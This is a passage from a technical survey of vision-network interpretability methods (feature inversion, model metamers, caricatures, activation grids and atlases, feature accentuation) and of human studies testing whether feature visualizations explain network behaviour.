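Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, a decoder, to turn codes back into photographs. Training minimizes the squared difference between the pixels of the decoder's output and those of the original. The best possible decoder $f$ then returns the average of all natural images with the given code:

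$$f(\Phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbf{x} \mid \Phi(\mathbf{x}) = \Phi_0\,\big] .$$

Suppose an image has two pixels and a bright dot is equally likely to be in either, so the image is (1, 0) or (0, 1). The layer keeps only the larger value, so both images have the code 1. The decoder returns the average of the two, (0.5, 0.5), which is a blur with the code 0.5. Optimization that starts from the noise (0.2, 0.1) instead returns (1, 0.1), a sharp dot whose position comes from that noise. Blur in a decoder's output therefore shows where images with the same code differ.

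A decoder also adds what it has learned about photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained some decoders on hand-designed features computed from grayscale pictures. These decoders often colored grass, sky and sea correctly even though the features contained no color, but the colors were sometimes wrong.

For AlexNet, the decoders recovered colors and the rough positions of objects even from the last layer. The optimized reconstructions were sharper, but those from higher layers had lost both. One possible reason for this apparent disagreement is that color changes the code only slightly. Suppose a code is $(1, 0.01c)$, where $c$ is 1 for red and −1 for green. An image with the wrong color has a normalized loss of only 0.0004, so a penalty or an early stop can easily leave the error in place. A decoder can still recover the color by multiplying the second number by 100.

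The decoder's knowledge of typical colors doesn't seem to explain the whole result. Dosovitskiy and Brox made green and blue versions of a photograph of a red apple, and reported that the decoder could reproduce the color precisely from the last layer. Blue apples are rare enough that a guess based on other photographs would probably have been wrong.

They also trained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder, which made reconstructions from the fifth convolutional layer almost perfect. The layer is therefore large enough to hold nearly the whole image, and ordinary AlexNet's reconstructions lack detail mostly because it was trained to classify. In the first fully connected layer, which units were active mattered much more than how active they were, since setting every nonzero activation to the same value hardly changed the reconstruction.

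*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributes the smoothness of these images to averaging. According to *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018), Dosovitskiy and Brox later added a reward for reconstructions that another network classifies as real photographs. This discourages blur, but any sharp detail that the code doesn't determine is a guess.

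### Can people recognize the matched images?

In neuroscience, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same color. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to networks. A model metamer is an image or sound that produces the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural one. If the network ignores the same differences as people do, people should recognize its metamer as the same kind of object as the original.

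Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this on a larger scale. They optimized from noise for 24,000 steps, with no image penalty. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the target image and its activations matched the target's better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training examples. They treated the slope of the target layer's ReLU as 1 everywhere so that inactive units would still pass back a gradient.

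The photographs came from 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose a category, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people identified about 89% of natural photographs. For most networks, people could fully recognize metamers from early layers, which look much like the original. Recognition then fell with depth in all ten standard networks and came close to chance in the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

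In a network that passes information only forward, two images with identical activations in one layer also have identical activations in every later layer. So if a metamer's activations in one layer match the photograph's closely enough, later layers have nearly the same activations for the noise as for the photograph.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, made the metamers significantly easier for people to recognize, though those from late layers were still harder than photographs. Other networks also recognized these metamers better, whereas they mostly failed on late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet50. Across all the networks, metamers that people found hard were generally hard for other networks too. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network and isn't required by the task.

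### How the loss can change the verdict

The reconstructions from AlexNet's deep layers contained recognizable parts of objects, while deep-layer metamers were mostly unrecognizable. Much of the difference comes from the penalties Mahendran and Vedaldi used. When Feather and colleagues added them, people recognized AlexNet's metamers more often, but still less often than metamers made without penalties from an adversarially trained AlexNet.

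In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) showed how much this choice matters. They generated images whose activations match those of a photograph, which they call identically represented inputs, in three ways: with no penalty, with penalties and transformations that favor smooth, natural-looking images, and with a term that rewards looking different from the photograph. The table shows the percentage of generated images that were closer to the photograph than to the noise they started from, according to the image-similarity measure LPIPS. The VGG16 networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, and the ResNet50 networks on ImageNet.

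| Network | No penalty | Favoring natural images | Favoring difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 0 | 16.25 | 0 |
| ResNet50, adversarial training | 51 | 45.75 | 14 |
| VGG16, ordinary training | 0 | 21.88 | 0 |
| VGG16, adversarial training | 0.25 | 41.41 | 1 |

Adversarial training seems to barely help VGG16 without a penalty, but with the natural-image penalty the same network scores 41%, close to the adversarially trained ResNet50. Every network scores poorly under the third loss.

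These percentages are rough, because each is an average over four versions of LPIPS that often gave different results. The 16.25% for the ordinary ResNet50 has a spread of 26 points, so one version must account for most of that average. Nanda and colleagues also asked people about the images made without a penalty. People chose the photograph 99.5% of the time for the adversarially trained ResNet50 and 5.3% for the ordinary one, while LPIPS gave about 54% and 0.4%. LPIPS ranked the two networks in the same order as people did, but with a gap of about 54 points instead of 94.

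The loss that favors natural images shows whether any natural-looking image fits the code. One always does, because the photograph itself fits, so a strong enough prior could make any network look good. The loss that favors difference shows how unlike the photograph a matching image can be. With no penalty, the result is whatever image the search reaches from noise. Nanda and colleagues recommend using no penalty to compare networks, and their results didn't depend much on the starting image. But such an image isn't a fair sample of the matching images either, because anything the code doesn't determine can stay as it was in the noise, as in the two-pixel example.

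A layer can also preserve the content of a photograph yet give the same output for a noisy image. Suppose a layer records only the left pixel of each pair. The right pixel could be anything in an arbitrary image, but if neighboring pixels in photographs always match, the left pixel determines it. A search that penalizes differences between neighbors would then recover the photograph exactly, while a search without the penalty would leave half the pixels as noise. Both images would match what the layer recorded. A weak, general penalty therefore makes sense for studying what a layer keeps about ordinary photographs, but it interferes with finding out which images the network treats as the same.

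### Newer networks

In 2023 Fel and colleagues extended inversion to vision transformers with MACO, their method that fixes the strengths of the waves that make up an image and optimizes only their phases. The fixed strengths determine the overall balance of coarse and fine detail in a reconstruction, so the reconstruction can't show whether the layer kept that balance.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) used MACO to optimize images toward a code that belongs to no photograph, with every activation in the next-to-last layer at zero. They wanted a neutral image to paste over parts of a picture when testing methods meant to find the important pixels. The usual normalization doesn't work for this target because it would divide by zero.

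Other recent work changes the constraints on the match. *MAME* (2025) brings human perceptual feedback into the search for metamers. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) optimizes one image to match the activations of several networks, switching networks every ten steps. At about 80% of the networks' depth, single networks gave unrecognizable images. Four convolutional networks together, including ResNet50 and the newer ConvNeXt, gave natural-looking, recognizable images without an image penalty. Four ordinary vision transformers together gave images that were neither natural-looking nor recognizable. Adversarially trained transformers gave natural-looking images that scored low on recognizability.

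The convolutional result fits the idea that each network discards some information that the others keep. But Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with classifiers and image-quality scores, not with people. Adding networks also adds constraints, so a clear image shows what the networks keep jointly, and any one of them may have lost part of it.

### Lost information or a failed search?

If a reconstruction looks nothing like the photograph, the first thing to check is how closely their codes match. A close match means that the code and any penalty used don't determine the missing detail. A poor match may only mean that the search failed or that the penalty was too strong. For AlexNet's first ReLU layer, only 2 of 400 metamers met Feather and colleagues' criteria under their strongest smoothing penalty, although early layers are the easiest to invert with a weaker one. If a second search,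 started from a slightly altered copy of the photograph, reaches a much better match than the search from noise, the first search got stuck.

Even a close match leaves some doubt about faint signals, as the color example shows. A decoder may find information that optimization missed, and is worth testing on unusual images, like the blue apple, where a guess based on its training images would be wrong.

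A good reconstruction doesn't show that later layers use the details it recovers. A convolutional layer may preserve the pattern of a carpet behind a dog because nothing has discarded it yet. For example, Dosovitskiy and Brox set the five highest class scores in AlexNet's final layer to zero and could still reconstruct the image about as well, because most of the information was in the scores of the other 995 classes. Those scores contain information about the photograph's colors and layout, but someone who reads only the top prediction never uses it. To find out whether a detail matters to the network, one has to change it in the photograph and see whether the output changes.

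## How does a caricature exaggerate what a layer sees?

Feature inversion stops when an image's activations match those of a photograph. A caricature goes further. It is an image whose activations in a chosen layer point the same way as the photograph's but are larger, so it exaggerates whatever the layer responded to. If $h_0$ holds the photograph's activations and $h$ those of the new image, the usual choice is the dot-times-cosine objective with $h_0$ as its target:

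$$J = (h \cdot h_0)\cos^n\theta .$$

Suppose a layer has two activations and the photograph gives $h_0 = (3, 4)$.

| Activations of the new image | Squared distance from $h_0$ | Cosine | Dot product | Dot product × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| (6, 8) | 25 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 20.25 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (10, 0) | 65 | 0.6 | 30 | 18 |

Inversion minimizes the squared distance to the photograph's activations, (3, 4), so it stops there, and (6, 8) has an error of 25. In a caricature, (6, 8) scores twice as high as (3, 4), and the score can keep rising until the pixel range, the regularizer or the network prevents a further increase. The cosine alone would give (0.3, 0.4) the same score as (3, 4), and the dot product alone would give (10, 0) a higher score than (3, 4).

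The formula varies between sources. In a blog post, mayukhdeb first tried squared distance, which gave little insight into the layer, then cosine, and finally the dot product times the cosine, with the power on the dot product instead of the cosine. A higher power then favors length over angle. With a target of (3, 4) and a power of 4, (10, 0) scores 486,000, while (3, 4) itself scores only 390,625.

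Mahendran and Vedaldi used the plain dot product under the name "caricaturization" and started the search from the photograph itself. Starting there makes the exaggeration easy to follow, but a fox still visible in the result may be left over from the photograph. Starting from noise avoids this. Lucid's "Caricature" example for InceptionV4 calls a function named `feature_inversion` with the cosine power set to 0, so it also uses the plain dot product.

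### Small differences can become large

Two photographs with nearly the same activations can have very different caricatures. Suppose no image can bring the sum of two activations above 20, and two photographs have activations (5.1, 4.9) and (4.9, 5.1). Under the plain dot product, their caricatures have activations (20, 0) and (0, 20), so a difference of 0.2 in each activation grows to 20. With a cosine power of 4, the caricatures have activations of about (10.25, 9.75) and (9.75, 10.25), which match the photographs' proportions much better.

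Weak activations can also produce a vivid caricature. The targets (0.03, 0.04) and (3, 4) have the same direction, so their objectives differ only by a constant factor, which an optimizer like Adam mostly cancels. A patch of blank wall that barely activates the layer can therefore have a caricature as striking as a dog's. Printing the length of $h_0$ next to the image would show readers when the original activations were weak.

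### Why the choice of axes doesn't matter

*Research: Caricatures*, an open note by Olah in Lucid's code repository, describes a caricature as having a "similar but more extreme activation pattern" to the original. Olah claims that caricatures are basis-free, meaning they don't depend on the axes of activation space, and that they can be compared between models. He labels the note unpublished research.

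The first claim is easy to prove for rotations. A rotation matrix $Q$ satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$, so

$$(Qh) \cdot (Qh_0) = h^\top Q^\top Q h_0 = h \cdot h_0 .$$

A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, so rotation preserves lengths too, and therefore cosines. Every image gets the same score before and after the rotation, and gradient ascent from the same noise takes the same steps.

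For instance, one rotation takes (3, 4) to (5, 0) and (6, 8) to (10, 0). The dot product is 50 before and after the rotation. But the photograph's value changes from 3 to 5 on the first axis and from 4 to 0 on the second, so images optimized for those two axes would change while the caricature stayed the same.

Caricatures are basis-free, so they are useful when a network's concepts don't correspond to its individual units. Olah also recommends them for debugging, because if feature visualization fails on a network, a caricature rules out a bad choice of unit as the cause. Inversion and the sum-of-squares version of DeepDream are also basis-free, since they depend only on lengths and distances.

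Mahendran and Vedaldi's version replaces negative entries of $h_0$ with zero, which makes the target's direction depend on the choice of axes. For example, a photograph with pre-ReLU values (3, −4) gets the target (3, 0). If we first rotate the axes so that the photograph lies at (5, 0), the replacement changes nothing and the target keeps its original direction. Activations read after ReLU have no negative entries, so the replacement doesn't affect them.

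Stretching channels unevenly does change a caricature. Suppose two images have activations (5, 2) and (2, 5), and the target is still (3, 4). Their dot products with the target are 23 and 26, so the second image scores higher. If we multiply the first channel by 10 everywhere, the target becomes (30, 4) and the dot products become 1,508 and 620, so the first image scores higher. But the next layer's weights can undo this scaling, as they could for the stripe unit earlier.

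Whitening the target removes this dependence. If we multiply every activation vector by an invertible matrix $A$, the second-moment matrix $M$ becomes $AMA^\top$, and

$$(Ah)^\top (AMA^\top)^{-1} (Ah_0) = h^\top M^{-1} h_0 .$$

The drawback is greater sensitivity to small differences. If one channel typically has values around 1 and another around 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, a change of 0.01 in the second counts as much as a change of 1 in the first, even if the second contains only noise.

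### Can caricatures compare two networks?

There is no reason to expect unit 5 of one network to detect the same thing as unit 5 of another, so comparing their images reveals little. Caricatures of the same photograph at least share a subject, and Olah calls them by far the simplest visualizations for comparing networks.

A difference between two caricatures can come from the search as well as from what the networks detect. Mahendran and Vedaldi found a large effect of this kind when they inverted HOG, a hand-designed description of an image that counts edge orientations in each small region. Standard HOG counts each edge toward a single orientation. When they let an edge count partly toward two neighboring orientations, the average reconstruction error fell from 36.6% to 11.6%. A related description, DSIFT, had a similar error of 9.4% but gave much more detailed pictures. A small change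 in how a system encodes edges can therefore make its images look much better or worse.

Different networks may also need different regularizers. In their inversions, Mahendran and Vedaldi weighted the match between codes at 300 relative to the penalties in early layers and at 1 in the deepest, and they lowered the weight at different depths in different networks. *Feature Accentuation*, a study of a related method, ran 50 photographs through InceptionV1 and VGG11. Within each network, much the same range of penalty strengths gave a visible but controlled change for all the photographs, but the range differed significantly between the two networks, so using the same setting for both is not automatically fair.

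A regularizer can even hide what distinguishes a network. Nanda and colleagues used a penalty that suppresses fine detail to make images look natural, and found that reconstruction with this penalty failed for images that consisted of fine detail. A caricature made with the same penalty could hide a network's sensitivity to such patterns.

It also isn't obvious which layers to compare across networks. A unit in the fifth convolutional layer can draw on 163 × 163 pixels in AlexNet but only 139 × 139 in VGG-M.

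One could measure how much each caricature exaggerates by dividing its dot product with the target by the photograph's own:

$$E = \frac{h \cdot h_0}{\lVert h_0 \rVert^2} .$$

The photograph has $E = 1$, and (6, 8) in the example has $E = 2$. Unlike the raw dot product, $E$ doesn't change if all of one network's activations are ten times larger. If two caricatures have similar values of $E$ and similar cosines, a difference between them that persists across several penalties and starting images is more likely to come from the networks. If one search reached $E = 5$ and the other $E = 1.2$, one picture may be clearer only because its network is easier to optimize.

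Controlled evidence is scarce. Olah's note lists future experiments that would change one thing at a time, such as a network's branches, training data or preprocessing, but the repository has been read-only since April 2024. The blog post by mayukhdeb shows caricatures of an elephant photograph that was slightly altered to make a network classify it as a potted plant. Leaves appear more strongly in some layers than in others, and mayukhdeb suggests looking for "culprit layers" this way. This is a single informal example, and a fairer test would also include caricatures of the unaltered photograph and of one with random alterations of the same size.

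### Activation grids

A caricature of a whole layer covers everything in the photograph at once. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* instead treats the activation vector at each position as a separate target, optimizes a small image for it and arranges the images in a grid. For mixed4d, this takes 14 × 14 = 196 images. The grid shows where in the photograph the layer responded to something like an ear or a snout.

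These small images all look about equally vivid, so the grid doesn't show how strongly the layer responded at each position. A second version shows this by scaling each cell's area with the length of its activation vector. A cell can still mix several features, because one activation vector may represent an ear, fur and part of the background.

Lucid's *Activation Grids*, the notebook for this method, points out that independent searches give an incoherent grid. In a photograph of a dog, some cells may show snouts facing left and others snouts facing right. The notebook's remedy is to split the 196 activation vectors into six groups by non-negative matrix factorization and build the image for position $i$ from a part of its own and parts that belong to the groups:

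$$P_i = 0.7\,U_i + 0.5\sum_{j=1}^{6} g_{ij}\,G_j .$$

Here $U_i$ is unique to the position, $G_j$ is common to group $j$, and $g_{ij}$ is the amount of group $j$ at that position. As in the interpolations between units, the shared parts make similar layouts more likely but don't guarantee them. If twenty cells all show a snout facing left, the snouts probably reflect the activations, but they may all face left because of $G_j$.

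To save memory, the notebook optimizes a random batch of 64 cells at each step. The groups apply only to the photograph they came from, so a second photograph needs a new factorization.

### Activation atlases

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes a way to map a layer's responses to a million photographs, rather than the single photograph a grid covers. The researchers ran one million ImageNet training images through InceptionV1 and kept one activation vector from each, at a random position away from the edges. They used an algorithm called UMAP to lay the vectors out in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. They then divided the layout into cells, averaged the vectors in each cell and optimized an image for every average. In their experience, 100,000 vectors were often enough.

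In the atlas for mixed4c, animal heads lead to fur, then to legs, bare ground, beaches and open water. Sand and water have separate cells in mixed4c but seem to merge into one feature by mixed5b. The researchers also estimated which classes each cell supports by averaging its activation vectors' contributions to each class logit. In mixed4d, the cells that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water.

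The researchers also tested a prediction based on the atlas. They compared the cells that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark", and noticed a shark cell that looked like a shark's teeth and pink mouth but also like the red stitching on a baseball. The corresponding feature in mixed5b supported several kinds of ball, most strongly "baseball". When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

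They then tried ten patches for each of several such comparisons, on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 2 of 5 images, or about 1 of 2 when they chose the best corner and size for each image. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the effect didn't come just from covering up the original object.

This experiment is much better evidence than the atlas picture alone, because the researchers predicted a specific error and then produced it. But they chose the patches by hand, tested one network, and found no such patch in some comparisons. The experiment shows that a person can use an atlas to find real weaknesses in a network, but not how often an interpretation of a cell is right.

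The average of a cell's activation vectors may not match any real activation. Suppose a cell contains the vectors (9, 0), (9, 0) and (0, 9), where the first channel responds to dogs and the second to cars. The average is (6, 3), so the optimized image may mix a dog with a car even though no photograph in the cell activated both channels. If the average is much shorter than the vectors, they point in different directions. Here the average has length 6.7, while every vector has length 9.

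Clustering the vectors in the original space would give averages closer to groups of real activations. The researchers tried this with k-means and other algorithms, but preferred the two-dimensional cells because the images for cluster centers looked worse and were harder to interpret. This is reasonable for a map that people will browse, though clearer images don't necessarily represent the activations more faithfully.

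Atlases also lack the main advantage that Olah claims for caricatures. An atlas's layout depends on the algorithm's settings, and similar features appear in unrelated places in different layers. The researchers say that comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks reveals almost nothing about how the networks differ.

### Strengthening one feature in a photograph

A caricature strengthens everything a layer detected, so it doesn't explain why one particular unit or class responded. *Feature Accentuation* starts from a photograph $\mathbf{x}_0$ and raises a single target while keeping the image close to the original:

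$$J = f(\mathbf{x}) - \lambda\lVert g(\mathbf{x}) - g(\mathbf{x}_0) \rVert ,$$

where $f$ is the target's activation and $g$ holds the activations of an earlier layer. At each step, the method applies the same random crops and noise to both images before comparing them.

Measuring closeness in an early layer works better than measuring it in pixels. Take three rows of four pixels: a dark row (all 0.4), a light row (all 0.6) and a striped row (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6). In squared pixel distance, the dark row is 0.16 from the light row but only 0.08 from the striped one. An edge detector with weights (−1, 1) gives 0 everywhere on both plain rows and 0.2 or −0.2 on the stripes, so its output separates the striped row from the other two, as a person would. A pixel penalty therefore lets faint patterns spread over the background, while a penalty in an early layer suppresses them. A penalty in a late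 layer allows too much change, and distortions appear.

The method can help explain a model's mistakes. When InceptionV1 labeled a barber shop as a truck, strengthening the truck class turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck.

To check whether the network processes accentuated images like photographs, the researchers accentuated 1,751 correctly classified images from 50 classes. At each layer, they correlated the activations of these images with those of other photographs of the same class. Ordinary feature visualizations had low correlations with the photographs. When the penalty was moderate, accentuated images had higher correlations with the photographs than the photographs had with each other. They seem to be unusually typical members of their class, but that doesn't necessarily make them good explanations of the photographs they started from.

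A more direct test of explanation involved nearly 300 people. For each of 50 units in mixed4e, the researchers picked an image crop that strongly activated the unit but produced quite different activations in the layer from the crop that activated the unit most. Participants saw one of two kinds of explanation, or none, and chose which of two new crops, both similar to the picked crop, would activate the unit.

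| Explanation | Correct | Units for which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 17 |
| Most activating crop | 55.9% | 14 |
| Accentuated crop | 58.4% | 22 |

The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021), but accentuation beat a plain dataset example by only 2.5 points, with standard errors of about 5 points each. The crops were also atypical by design, which favors an explanation made from the crop itself. Even then, people answered correctly only slightly more often than chance.

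Accentuation can also add features that weren't in the photograph. When the researchers strengthened "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the iguana took on features of a bus, although "school bus" was among the classes that the photograph most suppressed. An image that already shows the target perfectly would hardly change. So the amount of change doesn't reliably indicate how much of the feature the photograph contains. The paper recommends showing the changes only where the feature was important in the original photograph, with a threshold set from many photographs. Setting a separate threshold for each photograph would make even a trace of the feature look important.

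### Editing the activations instead of the image

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, avoid the search altogether. They change one sparse autoencoder feature in a vision transformer's activations, then use a separately trained decoder to turn the result into an image. For a patch with activation vector $h$, feature activation $z_k$ and decoder vector $w_k$, the edit is

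$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k\,w_k .$$

If $h = (3, 4)$, $z_k = 2$ and $w_k = (1, 0)$, setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature and gives (1, 4), while $\gamma = 4$ strengthens it and gives (9, 4). The edit adds only the change to the original vector, so it doesn't introduce the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. It applies only to the patches that account for at least 80% of the feature's activity in the image.

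Caricatures are meant to separate properties that occur together. Judging by the photographs that activated it, one bird feature could have been responding to pale tail feathers, tail pose or flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail bright white, which suggested that it responded to color.

For their main test, Gu and colleagues chose 1,000 features for each combination of four datasets and two networks, with five pairs of photographs per feature. The photographs in a pair were similar overall but differed greatly in how strongly they activated the feature. The language model GPT-5.6-Terra saw an explanation and had to pick the photograph that activated the feature more, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the results for DINOv3.

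| Explanation | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same, with edited images | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Both kinds, with edited images | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Adding edited images to both kinds of photograph helped in seven of the eight combinations, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The exception was DINOv3 on ImageNet. In these DINOv3 results, weakly activating photographs helped more than edited images, adding 6.7 points on NABirds compared with 1.9. They are also much easier to obtain. A language model did the judging, so the gains may not carry over to people.

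Like the decoders used for inversion, this one may add details of its own. Gu and colleagues checked part of this by running the finished images back through the network. For features of single patches, only 64.4% of edits moved the activation of the feature they were meant to illustrate in the intended direction.

The result was better, at 87.0%, for features of the classification token, which summarizes the whole image. The decoder can't use that token, so the edits were made to the patch features that most influenced the target. Following the target's gradient directly made the images collapse once the edit exceeded about 1% of the overall size of the patch activations. Combining the decoder vectors of 32 or more patch features allowed much larger edits and changed the target more selectively.

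## Do extreme activations show what units do on ordinary images?

Most of the objectives so far maximize some quantity. The resulting image is often a super-stimulus, meaning that it activates its target far more strongly than photographs do. But most ordinary images activate a unit only weakly or moderately, and they may do so for different reasons than the images that activate it most strongly.

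For example, suppose a unit computes

$$u = a + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b - 5),$$

where $a$ measures fur and $b$ measures fine stripes, each on a scale from 0 to 10. In photographs, $a$ goes up to 6 and $b$ never exceeds 5, so on every photograph the unit is simply a fur detector with a highest value of 6. An image with both at 10 scores 30, and 20 of that comes from the stripes. If the regularizer limits $a + b$ to 10, the best image has $a = 0$ and $b = 10$. It scores 20 and contains no fur at all.

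*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* measured such a gap. Its objective was one brain region's predicted activity minus the average over the rest of the cortex, with a mild penalty on the strength of the waves that make up the image. The table shows the model's predictions for the fusiform face area.

| Image | Predicted activity |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
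| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

The optimized image scored about four times as high as the photograph, but the study used only one photograph, and a search through thousands would probably have found a higher-scoring one. The study also made no brain recordings, so we don't know whether the image would activate the region in a person.

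The score was a poor guide to how much an image looked like a face. The highest-scoring optimized image for this region wasn't clearly the most face-like. Letting the optimizer use color instead of gray raised the score only from 0.339 to 0.343, but covered the face with fine, noise-like texture.

An optimized image can look unnatural and still activate its unit less than some photographs do. Görgün and colleagues compared the two for 90 hidden units of a ResNet50, using the 50 photographs that most activated each unit. An image made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues activated the unit more than a randomly chosen one of these photographs only about 31% of the time, and an image made with MACO did so about 26% of the time.

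### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

If an optimized image shows what a unit does, it should help people predict the unit's response to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using InceptionV1 and the channel objective. Participants saw reference images for a channel, which were either optimized images or photographs from the two ends of the channel's activation range. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from the top of the range and one from the bottom, would activate the channel strongly.

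In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 channels. The second had 23 participants, both experts and laypeople, and covered 80 other channels. It also varied the number of reference images.

| Experiment and reference images | Correct with optimized images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| I: nine for each end of the range | 82% | 92% |
| II: nine for each end of the range | 72% | 91% |
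| II: one for the top only | about 65% | 73% |

Without reference images, participants in the first experiment scored close to the chance level of 50%, so optimized images helped a lot, but photographs helped more. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than laypeople. Participants did only slightly better on channels chosen for being easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference wasn't significant, so the result doesn't seem to come from an unlucky choice of channels.

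Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because participants could match the kind of object without knowing which part of it the channel responds to. Colin and colleagues later made this shortcut harder to use when they compared units with dictionary elements. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural images are the right test because such explanations are meant to predict responses to them. That is reasonable, but the test covers only the two ends of the range of activations, so it doesn't show whether either kind of reference helps people tell a moderate response from a weak one.

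### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test in which overall resemblance is less useful. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation, so they needed to know which part of the photograph mattered.

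The network and the channel objective were the same as before. Each of the five conditions had fifty online participants, and each participant saw only one kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nine varied optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or mixed with optimized images, or blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Participants did significantly better with any kind of reference image than with none, but their scores didn't differ significantly between the kinds. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort or experience doesn't explain the low scores. Simple rules did nearly as well as people with reference images. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible scored about 63%, and so did always choosing the copy whose square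 covered the plainer area.

The ten-point advantage of photographs disappeared in this test, which suggests that resemblance accounted for part of that advantage. But the test was also much harder, so any method had less room to outperform the others. Accuracy varied a lot between channels and tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation.

Later studies, including one by Fel and colleagues in 2023, have reused the occlusion task to compare methods of making images. Görgün and colleagues tested 42 participants on nine hidden units of a ResNet50. Participants were right 87.3% of the time with the 2017 method, 88.9% with MACO and 95.2% with VITAL. These scores are far above 67%, but some of the photographs may have been easier, and the study reports no score for people who saw no reference images.

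None of these experiments tested arbitrary directions, pairs of units or caricatures. Borowski and colleagues list single neurons and combinations of units as future work. The results probably carry over to directions visualized with the plain dot product, since a channel is one such direction and the search can reach equally extreme activations. For pairs, photographs may be less useful, because a collection may contain no image that strongly activates both units. A caricature is about a single photograph, so in a fair test, people would say what a layer detected in that photograph. The closest evidence is the experiment on accentuated crops, where the difference from an ordinary dataset example was small.

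### Do networks process optimized images like photographs?

An optimized image of a cat might raise the "cat" logit in much the same way as a photograph of a cat does, or in a quite different way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared the two in an ordinary InceptionV1. They made ten optimized images for each of ten random classes. At every layer, they measured how similarly two images activated the network, using the rank correlation $r$ between the two sets of activations. They then placed the result on a scale set by real photographs:

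$$\frac{r_{\text{optimized}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}} .$$

Here $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{different}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{optimized}}$ is the average between a photograph and an optimized image of its class. If these were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.21, the score would be 0.1. A score of 1 means the optimized image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

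The score was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The low scores are more surprising in middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, than in early layers, which respond to colors and textures. If an optimized image of a cat has ears and fur like those of real cats, it should score well in the middle layers.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence is good for the class images they tested, and it agrees with the low correlations that *Feature Accentuation* found for ordinary visualizations. But the correlation compares activations position by position, so an image tiled with cat faces could have a low correlation even if each face activated the right channels. Averaging each channel over positions first would show how much of the difference comes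 from layout. The experiment also didn't cover images for hidden units, which are closer to the pixels than class outputs are.

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone can alter a network so that its visualizations mislead while its behavior on ordinary images hardly changes.

### What two extremes can't determine

The same paper examines how well we can predict a unit's activation for a new image, given only the images that produce its highest and lowest activations and those two values.

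Take an image with a single pixel $x$ between 0 and 1, and two possible units:

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2x).$$

Both units have their lowest value, 0, at $x = 0$ and their highest value, 1, at $x = 1$, so the same two extreme images describe both. But at $x = 0.5$ the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 1. The safest prediction there is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 for either unit, and we could have made it without looking at the images.

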